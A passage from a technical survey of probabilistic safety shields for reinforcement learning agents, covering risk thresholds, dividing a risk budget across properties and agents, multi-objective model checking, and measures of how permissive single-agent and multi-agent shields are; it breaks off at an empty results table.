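The model for such a shield is a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) because complete safety is often unattainable, or so restrictive that the agent can't explore. The term has a second meaning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), where the shield uses noisy sensor readings to make the agent's policy safer.

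### Absolute and relative thresholds

Let *m*(*s*) be the minimum risk in state *s*, meaning the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from there. The risk of taking action *a* in *s* is then

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) · *m*(*s′*),

where the sum runs over all next states *s′*. This figure assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after *a*.

An absolute threshold λ allows every action with a risk of at most λ. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer works this way, and if no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1, which allows *a* if

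δ · risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in *s*.

With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The two thresholds can give very different results:

| Risks of three actions | Absolute, λ = 0.05 | Relative, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.004, 0.04 | allows all three | allows only the first |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 | none qualifies, so it allows the first | allows the first two |
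| 0, 0.0001, 0.04 | allows all three | allows only the first |

A relative threshold always allows at least one action. But if some action has no risk, the threshold forbids every action that has any risk, as in the last row. Heck, Macák and colleagues found that this made the relative shield behave like an ordinary one on all their test problems (*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, 2026).

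### Risk over a whole run

Both thresholds judge one action at a time. Suppose that at every step a drone can fly around a pylon without risk or take a shortcut with a 0.001 chance of crashing. A shield with λ = 0.001 allows the shortcut every time, because each calculation assumes that the drone will take no more shortcuts afterwards. If it takes one at each of 100 steps, the probability of a crash is

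1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. Over 1,000 steps it is 63%.

Heck and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a power management problem. Without a shield, the agent had a 47.9% risk of a violation. They added a shield whose relative threshold used differences between risks instead of ratios, and tried limits of 1%, 5% and 20%. The risk stayed at 47.9% each time because the shield never blocked anything.

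The designer could lower the threshold to 0.0001 per step, which would keep the risk over 100 steps below 0.01. But this would also forbid a single action with a risk of 0.005, even though a limit of 0.01 on the whole run would allow it if the other steps carried no risk.

### Dividing a budget among properties

Suppose the whole run may have a total risk of at most 0.01, and the drone must avoid collisions, stay out of closed airspace and keep its battery charged. Let *B*ᵢ be the event that a run breaks property *i*. For any one policy, the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, gives

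P(*B*₁ or *B*₂ or *B*₃) ≤ P(*B*₁) + P(*B*₂) + P(*B*₃).

A run that breaks two properties counts once on the left and twice on the right. A run that breaks none counts on neither side, so the right side can't be smaller. The designer can therefore divide the budget in any way that adds up to 0.01:

| Property | Equal shares | Unequal shares |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions | 0.0033 | 0.001 |
| No closed airspace | 0.0033 | 0.003 |
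| Enough battery | 0.0033 | 0.006 |

The unequal division makes sense if a larger battery reserve would greatly shorten the drone's range while keeping farther from obstacles would cost little.

Control engineers often divide the budget among time steps as well. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) notes that *M* constraints over *N* steps need *NM* shares. With three constraints and 100 steps, splitting a budget of 0.01 equally makes each share about 0.000033. Grosso, Ocampo-Martínez and colleagues use equal shares to control drinking water networks.

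If the violations are independent, the designer can replace the sum with the exact value

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃),

where *p*ᵢ = P(*B*ᵢ). This makes almost no difference for small risks. Three independent risks of one in 300 give a total of 0.00997 instead of 0.01. For three risks of 0.2 the difference is larger, 0.488 instead of 0.6.

Independence is plausible for two robots in separate buildings, each with its own controller and sources of randomness, but much less plausible for two properties of one drone, because the same gust or decision can affect both. The formula overestimates the total risk, and so remains safe, when breaking one property makes breaking the other more likely, but it underestimates the risk when breaking one makes breaking the other less likely. For example, if an action breaks property 1 half the time and property 2 the other half, the total risk is 1.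 The formula gives 0.75, while the union bound gives 1.

### Why minimum risks can't be added

The union bound applies to the risks of one policy. Component shields usually start from the minimum risk for each property, and different policies may achieve these minimums. The drone in the canyon, where one action enters closed airspace and the other hits the trees, shows the problem:

| Policy in the canyon | Risk for property 1 | Risk for property 2 | Risk of breaking at least one |
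|---|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *a* or *b* with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Minimum over all policies | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The separate minimums add up to 0, yet every policy breaks one of the properties. If each property has its own shield with a threshold of 0.005, both shields compute a risk of exactly 0 for entering the canyon and let the drone fly in, so lowering the thresholds wouldn't help.

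The sum of the minimums can also be too high, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true minimum. For example, if every policy breaks both properties together with probability 0.3 and otherwise breaks neither, the sum is 0.6 but the true minimum is 0.3.

The designer can still add the limits of separate shields if each shield guarantees its limit for the whole run. Suppose any policy that obeys shield *i* breaks property *i* with probability at most *p*ᵢ. An agent that obeys all the shields follows a single policy that satisfies every limit, so by the union bound it breaks at least one property with probability at most the sum of the *p*ᵢ. But this requires the shields to always allow at least one action in common, which they don't in the canyon.

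### Finding one policy for all the properties

Multi-objective model checking avoids the problem by looking for one policy that meets all the limits. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, first published the method in 2007. For a mission of limited length, it works as follows:

1. Combine the MDP with the safety automaton for each property, so that every state records which properties the run has broken.
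2. For every state *s* and action *a*, introduce a variable *y*(*s*, *a*) for the expected number of times the agent takes *a* in *s*.
3. For every state before the end of the mission, require that the expected number of departures minus the expected number of arrivals equals the probability of starting there.
4. For every property *i*, require that the run ends with property *i* unbroken with probability at least 1 − *p*ᵢ.
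5. Solve these linear constraints. If they have a solution, the agent should choose *a* in *s* with probability *y*(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of *y*(*s*, *b*) over all actions *b*.

In the canyon, the drone acts once, so *y*(*a*) + *y*(*b*) = 1. Limits of 0.005 on both risks require *y*(*b*) ≥ 0.995 for property 1 and *y*(*a*) ≥ 0.995 for property 2. The sum would then be at least 1.99, so no solution exists, and the designer learns that the drone must not enter the canyon.

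When the properties compete, the agent may need to choose at random. In an example from Etessami and colleagues, three actions reach two goals with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). An agent that picks the first or third action with equal probability achieves (0.55, 0.25), which no single action does. The Pareto curve contains the achievable combinations where neither probability can rise without lowering the other. A designer can use it to see how much accepting more risk on one property would reduce the risk on another.

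The method takes time polynomial in the size of the combined model, but each property's automaton multiplies that size. Computing the whole Pareto curve can take even longer, because the curve can have more than polynomially many corners even with two properties. Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate it efficiently for a fixed set of properties. For the related problem of long-run averages, *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives an approximation that takes time exponential in the number of objectives.

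Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, made the computation up to 150 times faster and handled models more than ten times larger than the earlier tools could. Their algorithm repeatedly optimizes a weighted sum of the objectives by value iteration, which updates each state's value from the values of its possible successors.

A designer who cares only about the total risk doesn't have to divide the budget, because breaking at least one property is the same as breaking their conjunction, which is itself a safety property. The solver can minimize the probability of breaking the conjunction without the union bound, although it still needs the combined model.

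### Contracts with probabilities

Etessami and colleagues also use multi-objective model checking to analyse a system one component at a time. Suppose component 1 controls component 2, for example a navigation unit that sends commands to a motor. The designer proves two statements:

- If the inputs to component 1 satisfy φ₁ with probability at least *r*₁, its outputs satisfy φ₂ with probability at least *r*₂.
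- If the inputs to component 2 satisfy φ₂ with probability at least *r*₂, its outputs satisfy φ₃ with probability at least *r*₃.

Together they imply that if the inputs to the whole system satisfy φ₁ with probability at least *r*₁, its outputs satisfy φ₃ with probability at least *r*₃. Each proof covers only one component, so the solver does not have to build the full system. As with non-probabilistic contracts, this is simplest when the dependence between components runs in one direction.

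If two agents depend on each other, the designer can instead limit the probability that each is the first to break its obligation. Suppose each agent's shield keeps this probability at or below 0.005, whatever the other agent does. In any run with a violation, either one agent breaks its obligation first or both do so at the same moment, so the total risk is at most 0.01 by the union bound. This avoids circular reasoning, but each shield must still account for everything the other agent might do before the first violation.

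### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Multi-objective model checking finds one policy, but a learning agent needs to be able to choose among policies. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) limit the risk of the whole run while letting the agent choose its policy. They add the remaining risk budget *q* to the state *s*, so the agent's state becomes (*s*, *q*).

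At each step the agent picks a probability *x*(*a*) for every action *a*, along with a budget *q′*(*s′*) for every possible next state. The shield allows this choice if it meets two conditions:

- The expected next budget is no larger than the current one: Σ *x*(*a*) *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *q′*(*s′*) ≤ *q*, summed over all actions and next states.
- Every next state gets at least its minimum risk: *q′*(*s′*) ≥ *m*(*s′*).

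An unsafe state has a minimum risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. The probability of having reached an unsafe state by any step is therefore at most the expected budget at that step. The expected budget never rises, so this probability never exceeds the initial budget.

In the pylon example, let the drone start with a budget of 0.01. The first shortcut has a 0.001 chance of leading to a crash, which needs a budget of 1, so the budget *q′* after a safe passage must satisfy

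0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × *q′* ≤ 0.01.

This gives *q′* ≤ 0.00901. Repeating the calculation shows that the drone can take ten shortcuts and then choose an eleventh with a probability of at most 4.5%. After that, it must always fly around the pylon. It can use its ten shortcuts whenever they save the most time, whereas a fixed limit of 0.0001 per step would practically rule them out.

Building the shield requires computing the minimum risks. Ordinary value iteration approaches them from below, so stopping early could make the shield unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also computes upper bounds. Tighter upper bounds bring the best shielded policy closer to the best safe policy.

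They tested the shield on six environments with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05, including a Pac-Man game whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. The agents stayed within the limit throughout training and testing, and earned much more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for learning under constraints. The extra choices made learning slower than it was without a shield, especially on maps where the shortest path led through lava.

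This method handles one agent and one unsafe set. Combining several properties into one automaton would let it enforce a limit on their total risk. Giving each property its own budget is harder. In the canyon, each property has a minimum risk of 0, so a check against the separate minimums would accept two budgets of 0.005 even if no single policy can meet both. The designer would have to replace the separate minimums with the combinations of risks that a single policy can achieve from each state.

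### Moving risk to where it helps most

An equal division of the budget can waste much of it. Ono and Williams (2008), in *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, use a two-stage method that adjusts the division while planning. The upper stage divides the risk among the constraints, and the lower stage finds the best sequence of control inputs for that division. The algorithm repeats these steps:

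1. Find the best plan for the current shares.
2. Compute how much of its share each constraint actually uses.
3. Take back part of any unused risk and give it to the constraints that use their full shares.
4. Stop when the plan no longer improves noticeably.

Suppose three constraints have risk shares of 0.004, 0.003 and 0.003, but the best plan uses only 0.004, 0.001 and 0.001. Moving half of the unused risk, 0.002, to the first constraint changes the shares to 0.006, 0.002 and 0.002. They still add up to 0.01, and the old plan still satisfies them, so the next plan can't be worse.

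This avoids the canyon problem because the lower stage has to find a single plan that satisfies every constraint. But if no plan works with the initial shares, the algorithm has nothing to improve, and the designer has to try a different division.

Each round of the iterative algorithm solves one ordinary planning problem. Optimizing the shares exactly is generally a hard, non-convex problem, so the algorithm instead produces a slightly worse plan with less computation. Ono and Williams tested it on depth planning for an underwater vehicle. *Iterative Risk Allocation* applies the method to control with normally distributed disturbances and reports that one earlier approach was very conservative and another required a lot of computation.

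The result is a plan for a limited number of steps, so it doesn't give a learning agent a set of allowed actions. But a shield designer could use the same procedure to choose the shares for multi-objective model checking.

*Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) extends the idea to several agents through a market for risk. Each agent calculates how much risk it would buy at the current price. The price rises if the agents' total demand exceeds the risk budget and falls if it is below the budget, until the two match. The agents can plan separately, but they have to communicate while agreeing on the price.

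### Combining the risks from several adversaries

Jansen and colleagues split the computation by adversary. They learn the ghosts' behaviour from observation and build a shield that protects one agent, such as Pac-Man, from them. A model of the whole game has about 10⁵⁰ states. Leaving out the dots that Pac-Man collects reduces this to about 10¹², which is still far too many to check at once.

They therefore compute the risk from each ghost separately and combine the results by the inclusion-exclusion principle. For two ghosts with risks *r*₁ and *r*₂, the combined risk is

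*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂.

Risks of 0.02 and 0.03 give 0.0494. The formula assumes that being caught by one ghost is independent of being caught by the other.

Even if the ghosts move independently, this assumption can fail because Pac-Man reacts to both. Each separate risk is also a minimum over Pac-Man's later choices, so the canyon problem can return. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor and a ghost is closing in from each end, still several cells away. Pac-Man can escape the left ghost by going right and the right ghost by going left. After one step in either direction, Pac-Man has time to turn back, so each action has a risk of 0 from either ghost. Combining these risks also gives 0, even though Pac-Man is trapped. The shield detects the danger only when a ghost is so close that turning back no longer helps.

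A designer can avoid this by choosing a fixed escape route that doesn't depend on how the ghosts move. If the ghosts don't react to each other, the risks along this route are independent, and a small model with just Pac-Man and one ghost is enough to compute each one. The formula then gives the exact risk of the route. That risk is only an upper bound on the minimum risk, since Pac-Man could do at least as well by reacting to the ghosts.

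The shield's results over 300 training games grew worse with more ghosts:

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to build the shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | 0% | 0% |

Shielded agents scored higher in all four mazes. Jansen and colleagues attribute the low win rates against three or four ghosts to the shield's ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately may also have contributed, because it takes more than one ghost to surround Pac-Man. The mazes also grew with the number of ghosts, so the results don't separate these causes.

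### Why no probabilistic shield is the most permissive

For ordinary safety properties, the union of all correct shields is also correct. Heck and colleagues prove that this fails for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1. In their example, the risk limit is 0.5 and the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and an action that always leads to a violation.

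| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Total risk | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| unsafe | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | unsafe | 0.5 | yes |
| unsafe | unsafe | 1 | no |

When the agent proposes the unsafe action in state 1, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done in state 2. If it allows the unsafe action in both states, the total risk can reach 1. If it blocks the action in one of them, it interferes with a policy within the limit. So no shield can enforce the limit and leave every policy within the limit unchanged.

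Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by making the agent divide its budget between the two states before the random outcome is known, for example 1 for state 1 and 0 for state 2. This allows every acceptable policy, but the agent has to commit to a plan for situations that may never arise.

Heck and colleagues keep the usual interface, in which the shield receives only the agent's current choice. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it checks the choices it blocked and permits those that keep the worst possible total risk within the limit. The order in which it permits them matters because allowing a useless risk early may leave no budget for a useful one.

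The shield must not make these changes during an episode. In the example, it would permit the unsafe action in whichever state the agent reached, because it had not yet permitted the one in the other state. The total risk would then be 1, even though each version of the shield was safe by itself.

These are some of the results for agents that ignored safety. Each cell gives the risk of a violation and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed:

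| Environment | Limit | Ordinary shield | Difference-based threshold | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.10 | 0, 2% | 0, 2% | 0.100, 20% |
| Power management | 0.01 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79% |
| Small drone map | 0.20 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% |
| Large drone map | 0.20 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% |

The online shield stayed within the limit and allowed more than an ordinary shield in all four cases. On the large drone map, the difference-based threshold allowed even more and stayed within the limit, but without a guarantee. The online shield checked at least 700 choices a second and used less than 500 MB of additional memory.

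### When the probabilities are unknown

All these guarantees depend on the model's probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate these probabilities from samples and compute an interval for each. Their shield then applies the budget condition with the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

The union bound also applies to the confidence intervals for a model's unknown probabilities. If there are 1,000 intervals and the designer wants 95% confidence in all of them together, dividing the allowed error equally lets each interval be wrong with a probability of at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The bound is valid here because all the errors concern the same set of samples.

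The confidence level is separate from the risk limit. With 95% confidence and a limit of 0.01, the overall probability of a violation could be as high as 0.06, because the shield guarantees nothing if an interval is wrong. Sampling also can't prove that a transition never occurs, so the designer has to know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each.

In experiments with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action, the robust shields met their safety limits. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often failed to meet them with small or moderate samples. The robust shields earned less reward when data were scarce, and sometimes the intervals were too wide for any shield to exist. Each test used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, which is too few to measure a risk of 1%. The evidence for such low limits therefore comes mainly from the proof.

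*ProSh* (2025) also tracks a risk budget but doesn't need a model of the environment. Its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network estimates the remaining risk, and its theory mainly covers deterministic environments.

### Several properties and several agents

The recent methods with guarantees for the whole run still cover only part of what a designer of component shields needs:

| Method | Limit for the whole run | Several properties | Several agents |
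|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | No | As one combined formula | One shielded agent, with adversaries treated as independent |
| Pranger and Könighofer | No, the threshold applies to each action | As one combined formula | Yes, with all unshielded agents treated as opponents |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) | Yes | As one combined property with one budget | No |
| Heck and colleagues, online shield | Yes | As one combined set of bad states | No |
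| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) | Yes, with a chosen confidence | As one combined formula with one budget | No, they leave games with several players to future work |

A designer can treat a team as a single agent with joint actions and use one of the methods for the whole run, but this again requires a central model and communication between agents. To keep the agents separate, the designer can give each one a share of the risk budget and build its shield against the worst behaviour of the others. The union bound then limits the team's total risk, though shields that meet such a strict requirement may not exist. With probabilistic contracts, each agent could rely on the others' limits, but the designer would have to find suitable obligations and divide the risk among them at the same time.

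## Measuring how much safe behaviour a split forbids

A set of shields can keep a team safe by allowing almost nothing, as Yang and Yoshida's cautious shield did, so the designer also needs to know how much safe behaviour the shields forbid.

### Choosing a baseline

The natural baseline is the most permissive central shield for the same model and safety rule. The loss due to the split is the behaviour that this shield allows but the component shields forbid. A split by property causes no loss if the designer re-solves the combined game.

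If the central shield is too large to compute, the designer can compute it for a reduced instance with fewer agents or a smaller map. The reduced instance should be as crowded as the full system. Removing half the robots from a warehouse without shrinking the floor makes encounters rarer, so the split will look less restrictive than it is.

Pair shields can also serve as a baseline if the safety rule concerns only pairs of agents and the other agents can't affect how a pair moves. Any joint action that the central shield allows must be safe for every pair, so the pair shields together allow at least as much as the central shield. Using them as the baseline can therefore underestimate the share of safe behaviour that a split keeps, but can't overestimate it.

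Shields with a risk limit have no unique baseline, because no safe shield allows every policy within the limit. Heck and colleagues define "saturated" shields, which are safe but would exceed the limit if they allowed any other policy. A model usually has many saturated shields, and they may allow quite different policies, so the measured loss depends on which one the designer chooses as the baseline.

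### Five measures

Let *C*(*s*) be the set of joint actions that the central shield allows in state *s*, and let *R*(*s*) be the action rectangle that the local shields allow.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the winning region kept | States in which the component shields work, divided by states in which the central shield works | How many actions remain in those states |
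| Share of safe joint actions kept | Size of *R*(*s*) divided by size of *C*(*s*), averaged over states | Which actions are useful, and how often the team needs them |
| Average mask size | Each agent's allowed actions divided by its available actions, averaged over agents and states | Which combinations of actions remain |
| Frequency and cost of interventions | How often the shields change a proposed action, weighted by the cost of the change | Safe behaviour that the tested agents never attempt |
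| Loss of return | Return under the central shield minus return under the component shields | Other tasks, and whether the shields or the learner caused the loss |

The share of the winning region that a split keeps can mislead in both directions. For the two robots that must pick different numbers and can't wait, a central shield works in both *s*₀ and *s*₂, but separately synthesized local shields work only in *s*₂. These local shields keep half of the winning region but are useless because the robots start in *s*₀. Cutting a central shield with Melcer and colleagues' algorithm always keeps the whole winning region, even if it leaves only one joint action in each state.

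An average over all states can also hide where the losses occur. Melcer and colleagues' local shields kept about 95% of the safe joint actions on grid maps, but most of the actions they lost were in states where agents were close together. Averaging only over states where the central shield forbids something would make such losses easier to notice.

Adalat and colleagues call mask size "cardinality permissiveness". It is easy to compute because it doesn't require a central shield. But they warn that a large mask may keep many low-value actions while excluding the coordinated ones with the highest value.

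An agent never proposes a forbidden action under a masking shield, so to count interventions the designer has to record what the agent would have chosen without the mask.

### Ten agents and one permission

Suppose ten agents each choose 0 or 1, and at most one may choose 1. The central shield allows 11 of the 1,024 joint actions: the one where every agent chooses 0, and the ten where exactly one agent chooses 1.

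Local shields can let only one agent choose 1, because any two agents with that permission might use it at the same time. The largest rectangle therefore lets one agent choose freely and makes the other nine choose 0. It keeps two of the 11 safe joint actions, or 18%. But the free agent has 100% of its actions and each of the others has 50%, so the average mask size is

(1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 55%.

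With *n* agents, the central shield allows *n* + 1 joint actions and the largest rectangle still contains two of them, so the share kept is 2/(*n* + 1). The average mask size is (*n* + 1)/(2*n*), which stays above one half.

| Agents | Safe joint actions | Share kept by the largest rectangle | Average mask size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6 | 33% | 60% |
| 10 | 11 | 18% | 55% |
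| 100 | 101 | 2% | 50.5% |

A test with two agents would therefore greatly underestimate the loss for ten. This matters for published comparisons, since ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could compare regional shields with a central one only for two agents. A designer should measure the loss for several numbers of agents and see how it changes.

In this example, the pair shields give the exact baseline. Each of the 45 pair shields forbids only (1,1), and together they allow the same 11 joint actions as the central shield. Communication lets the team keep more of these actions. If *k* agents share one shield and the rest always choose 0, the team keeps *k* + 1 joint actions, so letting five agents communicate raises the share of the 11 that it keeps from 18% to 55%.

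The frequency of interventions depends on what the agents want to do. Suppose each agent independently proposes 1 with the same probability:

| Probability of proposing 1 | Steps with an intervention, central shield | Steps with an intervention, local shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 8.6% |

When the agents rarely propose 1, both shields intervene less, but the local shields intervene about 20 times as often as the central one.

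The loss of return depends on the task. If the team earns a point whenever any agent chooses 1, the local shields don't reduce the return, because the free agent can choose 1 at every step. If each agent has to choose 1 once to finish its own job, nine of the ten jobs are never finished. But if the agents share a clock, permission to choose 1 can pass to a different agent at each step, and all ten finish within ten steps, as they could under a central shield. In all three cases the shields allow 18% of the safe joint actions at every step.

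### Most permissive strategies beyond safety

*Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) studies permissiveness in games more general than safety games, comparing strategies by the runs they allow. One strategy is at least as permissive as another if, from every state where the other wins, it allows every run the other allows.

Bernet and colleagues work with parity games, in which every state has a number and the controlled side wins an infinite run if the smallest number that keeps recurring is even. These games can express rules about what must happen again and again. Safety games always have a most permissive winning strategy, and Bernet and colleagues prove that, conversely, any parity game that has one is essentially a safety game.

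The proof starts from an infinite run that stays in the winning region but loses, such as a drone hovering forever instead of delivering its parcel. For every finite prefix of this run, some winning strategy follows the prefix and then goes on to win. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all these prefixes, and so would allow the whole losing run. Therefore, if a most permissive strategy exists, every infinite run that stays in the winning region wins.

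Bernet and colleagues pursue a weaker goal. They call a strategy permissive if it allows every run of every winning strategy that is memoryless (its choices depend only on the current state). A permissive strategy always exists. To find one, they add counters that limit how often a run may visit states with a given odd number before it visits one with a smaller number. Exceeding the limit counts as a violation, which turns the problem into a safety game. If three odd numbers each label four states, the counters have 5³ = 125 combinations, and the game grows by about that factor.

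The definition needs a further limit in Muller games, where the winner depends on which set of states is visited infinitely often. Winning such games may require memory, so *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (2012) proposes covering all winning strategies up to a chosen memory size.

Strategy templates, the lists of conditions on moves that some contracts use, are another compromise. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) show in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* that a template covers every winning strategy in a safety game. For goals that must be met repeatedly, a template can miss some winning strategies.

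In one example, the agent must keep returning to *d*. From *a* it can go to *d* directly or go to *b*, where the environment sends it either to *d* or back to *a*. If the agent keeps visiting *a*, the template requires it to keep taking the direct move. But the agent could also win by trying *b* first and going directly only after the environment has sent it back. The template excludes this winning strategy because the agent never takes the direct move if the environment always sends it on to *d*.

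Resolving conflicts between templates for different goals can also lose winning states, but Anand and colleagues recovered the whole winning region in all 1,400 games they tested. This result doesn't show what share of the winning strategies the templates kept.

### Penalties for blocked moves

A numerical penalty lets us compare two strategies even if neither allows everything the other does. In *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009) assign a penalty to each move that a strategy blocks. They prove that when the goal is to reach a target, a lowest-penalty strategy that needs no memory always exists and can be computed in polynomial time.

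*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* measures permissiveness by the average penalty per step for blocking moves over an infinite run. In one example, the agent must keep returning to a target, so its strategy must sometimes block it from staying where it is, which carries a penalty of 2. Blocking that move once every 100 steps gives an average of 0.02. If the intervals between blocks grow forever, the average falls to zero, but the strategy then needs infinite memory. A finite-memory shield can therefore get as close to the optimum as the designer likes, but can't reach it.

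Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, extend penalties to models with probabilities. Their controllers allow several actions in each state while guaranteeing, for example, that a robot needs at most five moves on average to reach its goal. The designer sets a penalty ψ(*s*, *a*) for blocking action *a* in state *s*, with higher values for more important actions. The static penalty is

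Σ ψ(*s*, *a*), summed over all states *s* and all actions *a* blocked in *s*.

The dynamic penalty is the highest expected total along a run that follows the controller. It gives little weight to actions blocked in states that the system rarely visits.

If every blocked action has a penalty of 1, the most permissive shield for the drone in the windy corridor has a static penalty of 3, because it blocks one action in cell 2 and two in cell 3. A shield that always sends the drone back from cell 2 has a penalty of 4. Only the difference of 1 is avoidable, so a designer should subtract the central shield's penalty before judging a split. The subtraction matters even more for the ten agents, because the central shield blocks 1,013 of the 1,024 joint actions and the local shields block 1,022, which makes them look almost equally strict.

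Dräger and colleagues give a robot example in which a limit of five expected moves forces the controller to block one action, for a penalty of 1. A controller that chooses its allowed set at random can meet the same limit with a penalty of 0.7. The controller doesn't have to block anything if the limit is 16 moves.

When a controller chooses at random which actions to allow, there may also be no best controller. Suppose an agent can wait or leave, and must eventually leave. A controller that forbids waiting with probability 0.01 at each step guarantees this with a static penalty of 0.01. Any smaller positive probability also works and reduces the penalty in proportion, but a controller that never forbids waiting fails. If the allowed set in each state is fixed, there are finitely many controllers, so a best one exists whenever any controller works.

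Finding the best controller is NP-hard even with fixed sets. Dräger and colleagues use mixed integer linear programming, with a variable for each state and action that is 1 if the controller allows the action and 0 if it doesn't. The solver produces a series of increasingly permissive controllers, all of which meet the guarantee, so the designer can stop it early.

A strategy with a low penalty may perform worse. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) therefore treats the penalty and the worst-case cost of reaching a goal as separate objectives. In one example, the lowest possible penalty is 2, but a strategy with that penalty can't guarantee a cost below 16. The designer can prioritise either objective or compare the trade-offs.

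### Minimum-cost shields for several agents

A penalty for blocked moves applies even if no agent wants to make those moves. A replacing shield can instead minimize the cost of the corrections it actually makes. Könighofer (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for AI*, a talk that covers work with Bharadwaj and others on multi-agent systems, describes two cost functions. One counts the corrected agents, and the other assigns different costs to different agents. Both have the form

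cost = Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over all agents *i* whose action the shield changes.

Suppose only agents 3, 5 and 8 of the ten propose 1. A central shield has to change two of these actions. If the penalty is 4 for changing agent 5's action and 1 for changing either of the others, the correction with the lowest total penalty changes the actions of agents 3 and 8, for a total of 2. Local shields that reserve the permission for agent 1 would change all three actions, for a total of 6, even though agent 1 did not propose 1.

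Always choosing the correction that interferes least could make the same agent give way every time. Könighofer therefore adds "fair shielding", which avoids repeated interference with one agent, and uses a warehouse as a case study. A small correction may also lead to a state that needs many more corrections, so the designer should minimize long-run interference rather than interference at each step.

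A shield must receive all the agents' proposals to choose among them, so this method still requires communication. But it gives a useful baseline for interventions, because it shows how many corrections the safety rule itself makes necessary.

### Why a stricter shield can raise the return

A stricter shield only removes options, so it can't raise the best return a planner with full information could achieve. It can still help agents that learn by trial and error, because they have fewer actions to explore.

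Suppose the ten agents earn a point whenever exactly one of them chooses 1, and each starts by proposing 0 or 1 at random. Three different shields all allow the team to earn a point at every step once it has learned how:

| Shield | Chance of a point per step at the start |
|---|---|
| Central, replaces every unsafe joint action with all zeros | 1% |
| Local, only agent 1 may choose 1 | 50% |
| Central, changes as few actions as possible | 99.9% |

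With the local shields, only agent 1 has anything to learn, and it earns a point half the time from the start. With the first central shield, the agents almost never earn a point, because nearly all their proposals are unsafe. With the minimum-cost shield, they earn a point whenever at least one of them proposes 1. But the reward depends so little on their proposals that they may never learn to coordinate without the shield.

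A shield can also be deliberately stricter than safety requires. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) proposes blocking both unsafe actions and actions that can never be part of an optimal solution, to reduce exploration. Such a shield scores worse on any measure that counts allowed actions, but it forbids no optimal behaviour. But if the designer wrongly blocks an action that the best policy needs, the agents can't recover the lost return by learning longer.

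### Separating the sources of loss

A low return may come from the split, the abstraction or the learner. The abstraction is the simplified model used to compute the shields; for example, it might round a robot's position to the nearest metre. On one of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' maps, agents with regional shields earned about half as much reward as agents with a central shield, but this comparison alone doesn't show whether the regional shields blocked useful actions or the agents learned badly.

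A designer can separate these causes on a reduced instance in the following way:

1. Compute a central shield from a detailed model and another from the abstraction. Compute the component shields from the same abstraction.
2. Check that the central shield for the abstraction allows every joint action that the component shields allow. Any exception means that one of the shields is wrong.
3. Measure the shares of the winning region and of the safe joint actions that the split keeps, both over all states and over those the team can reach.
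4. Run one fixed policy without a shield in a simulator, and record how often each shield would have intervened. Using the same policy for every shield keeps differences in learning out of the comparison.
5. Use a planner that knows the full state to compute the best return under each shield.
6. Train the agents several times under the central shield for the abstraction and under the component shields, with the same starting positions and training time.

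Suppose the returns are as follows:

| Shield | Model used to compute it | Who chooses the actions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
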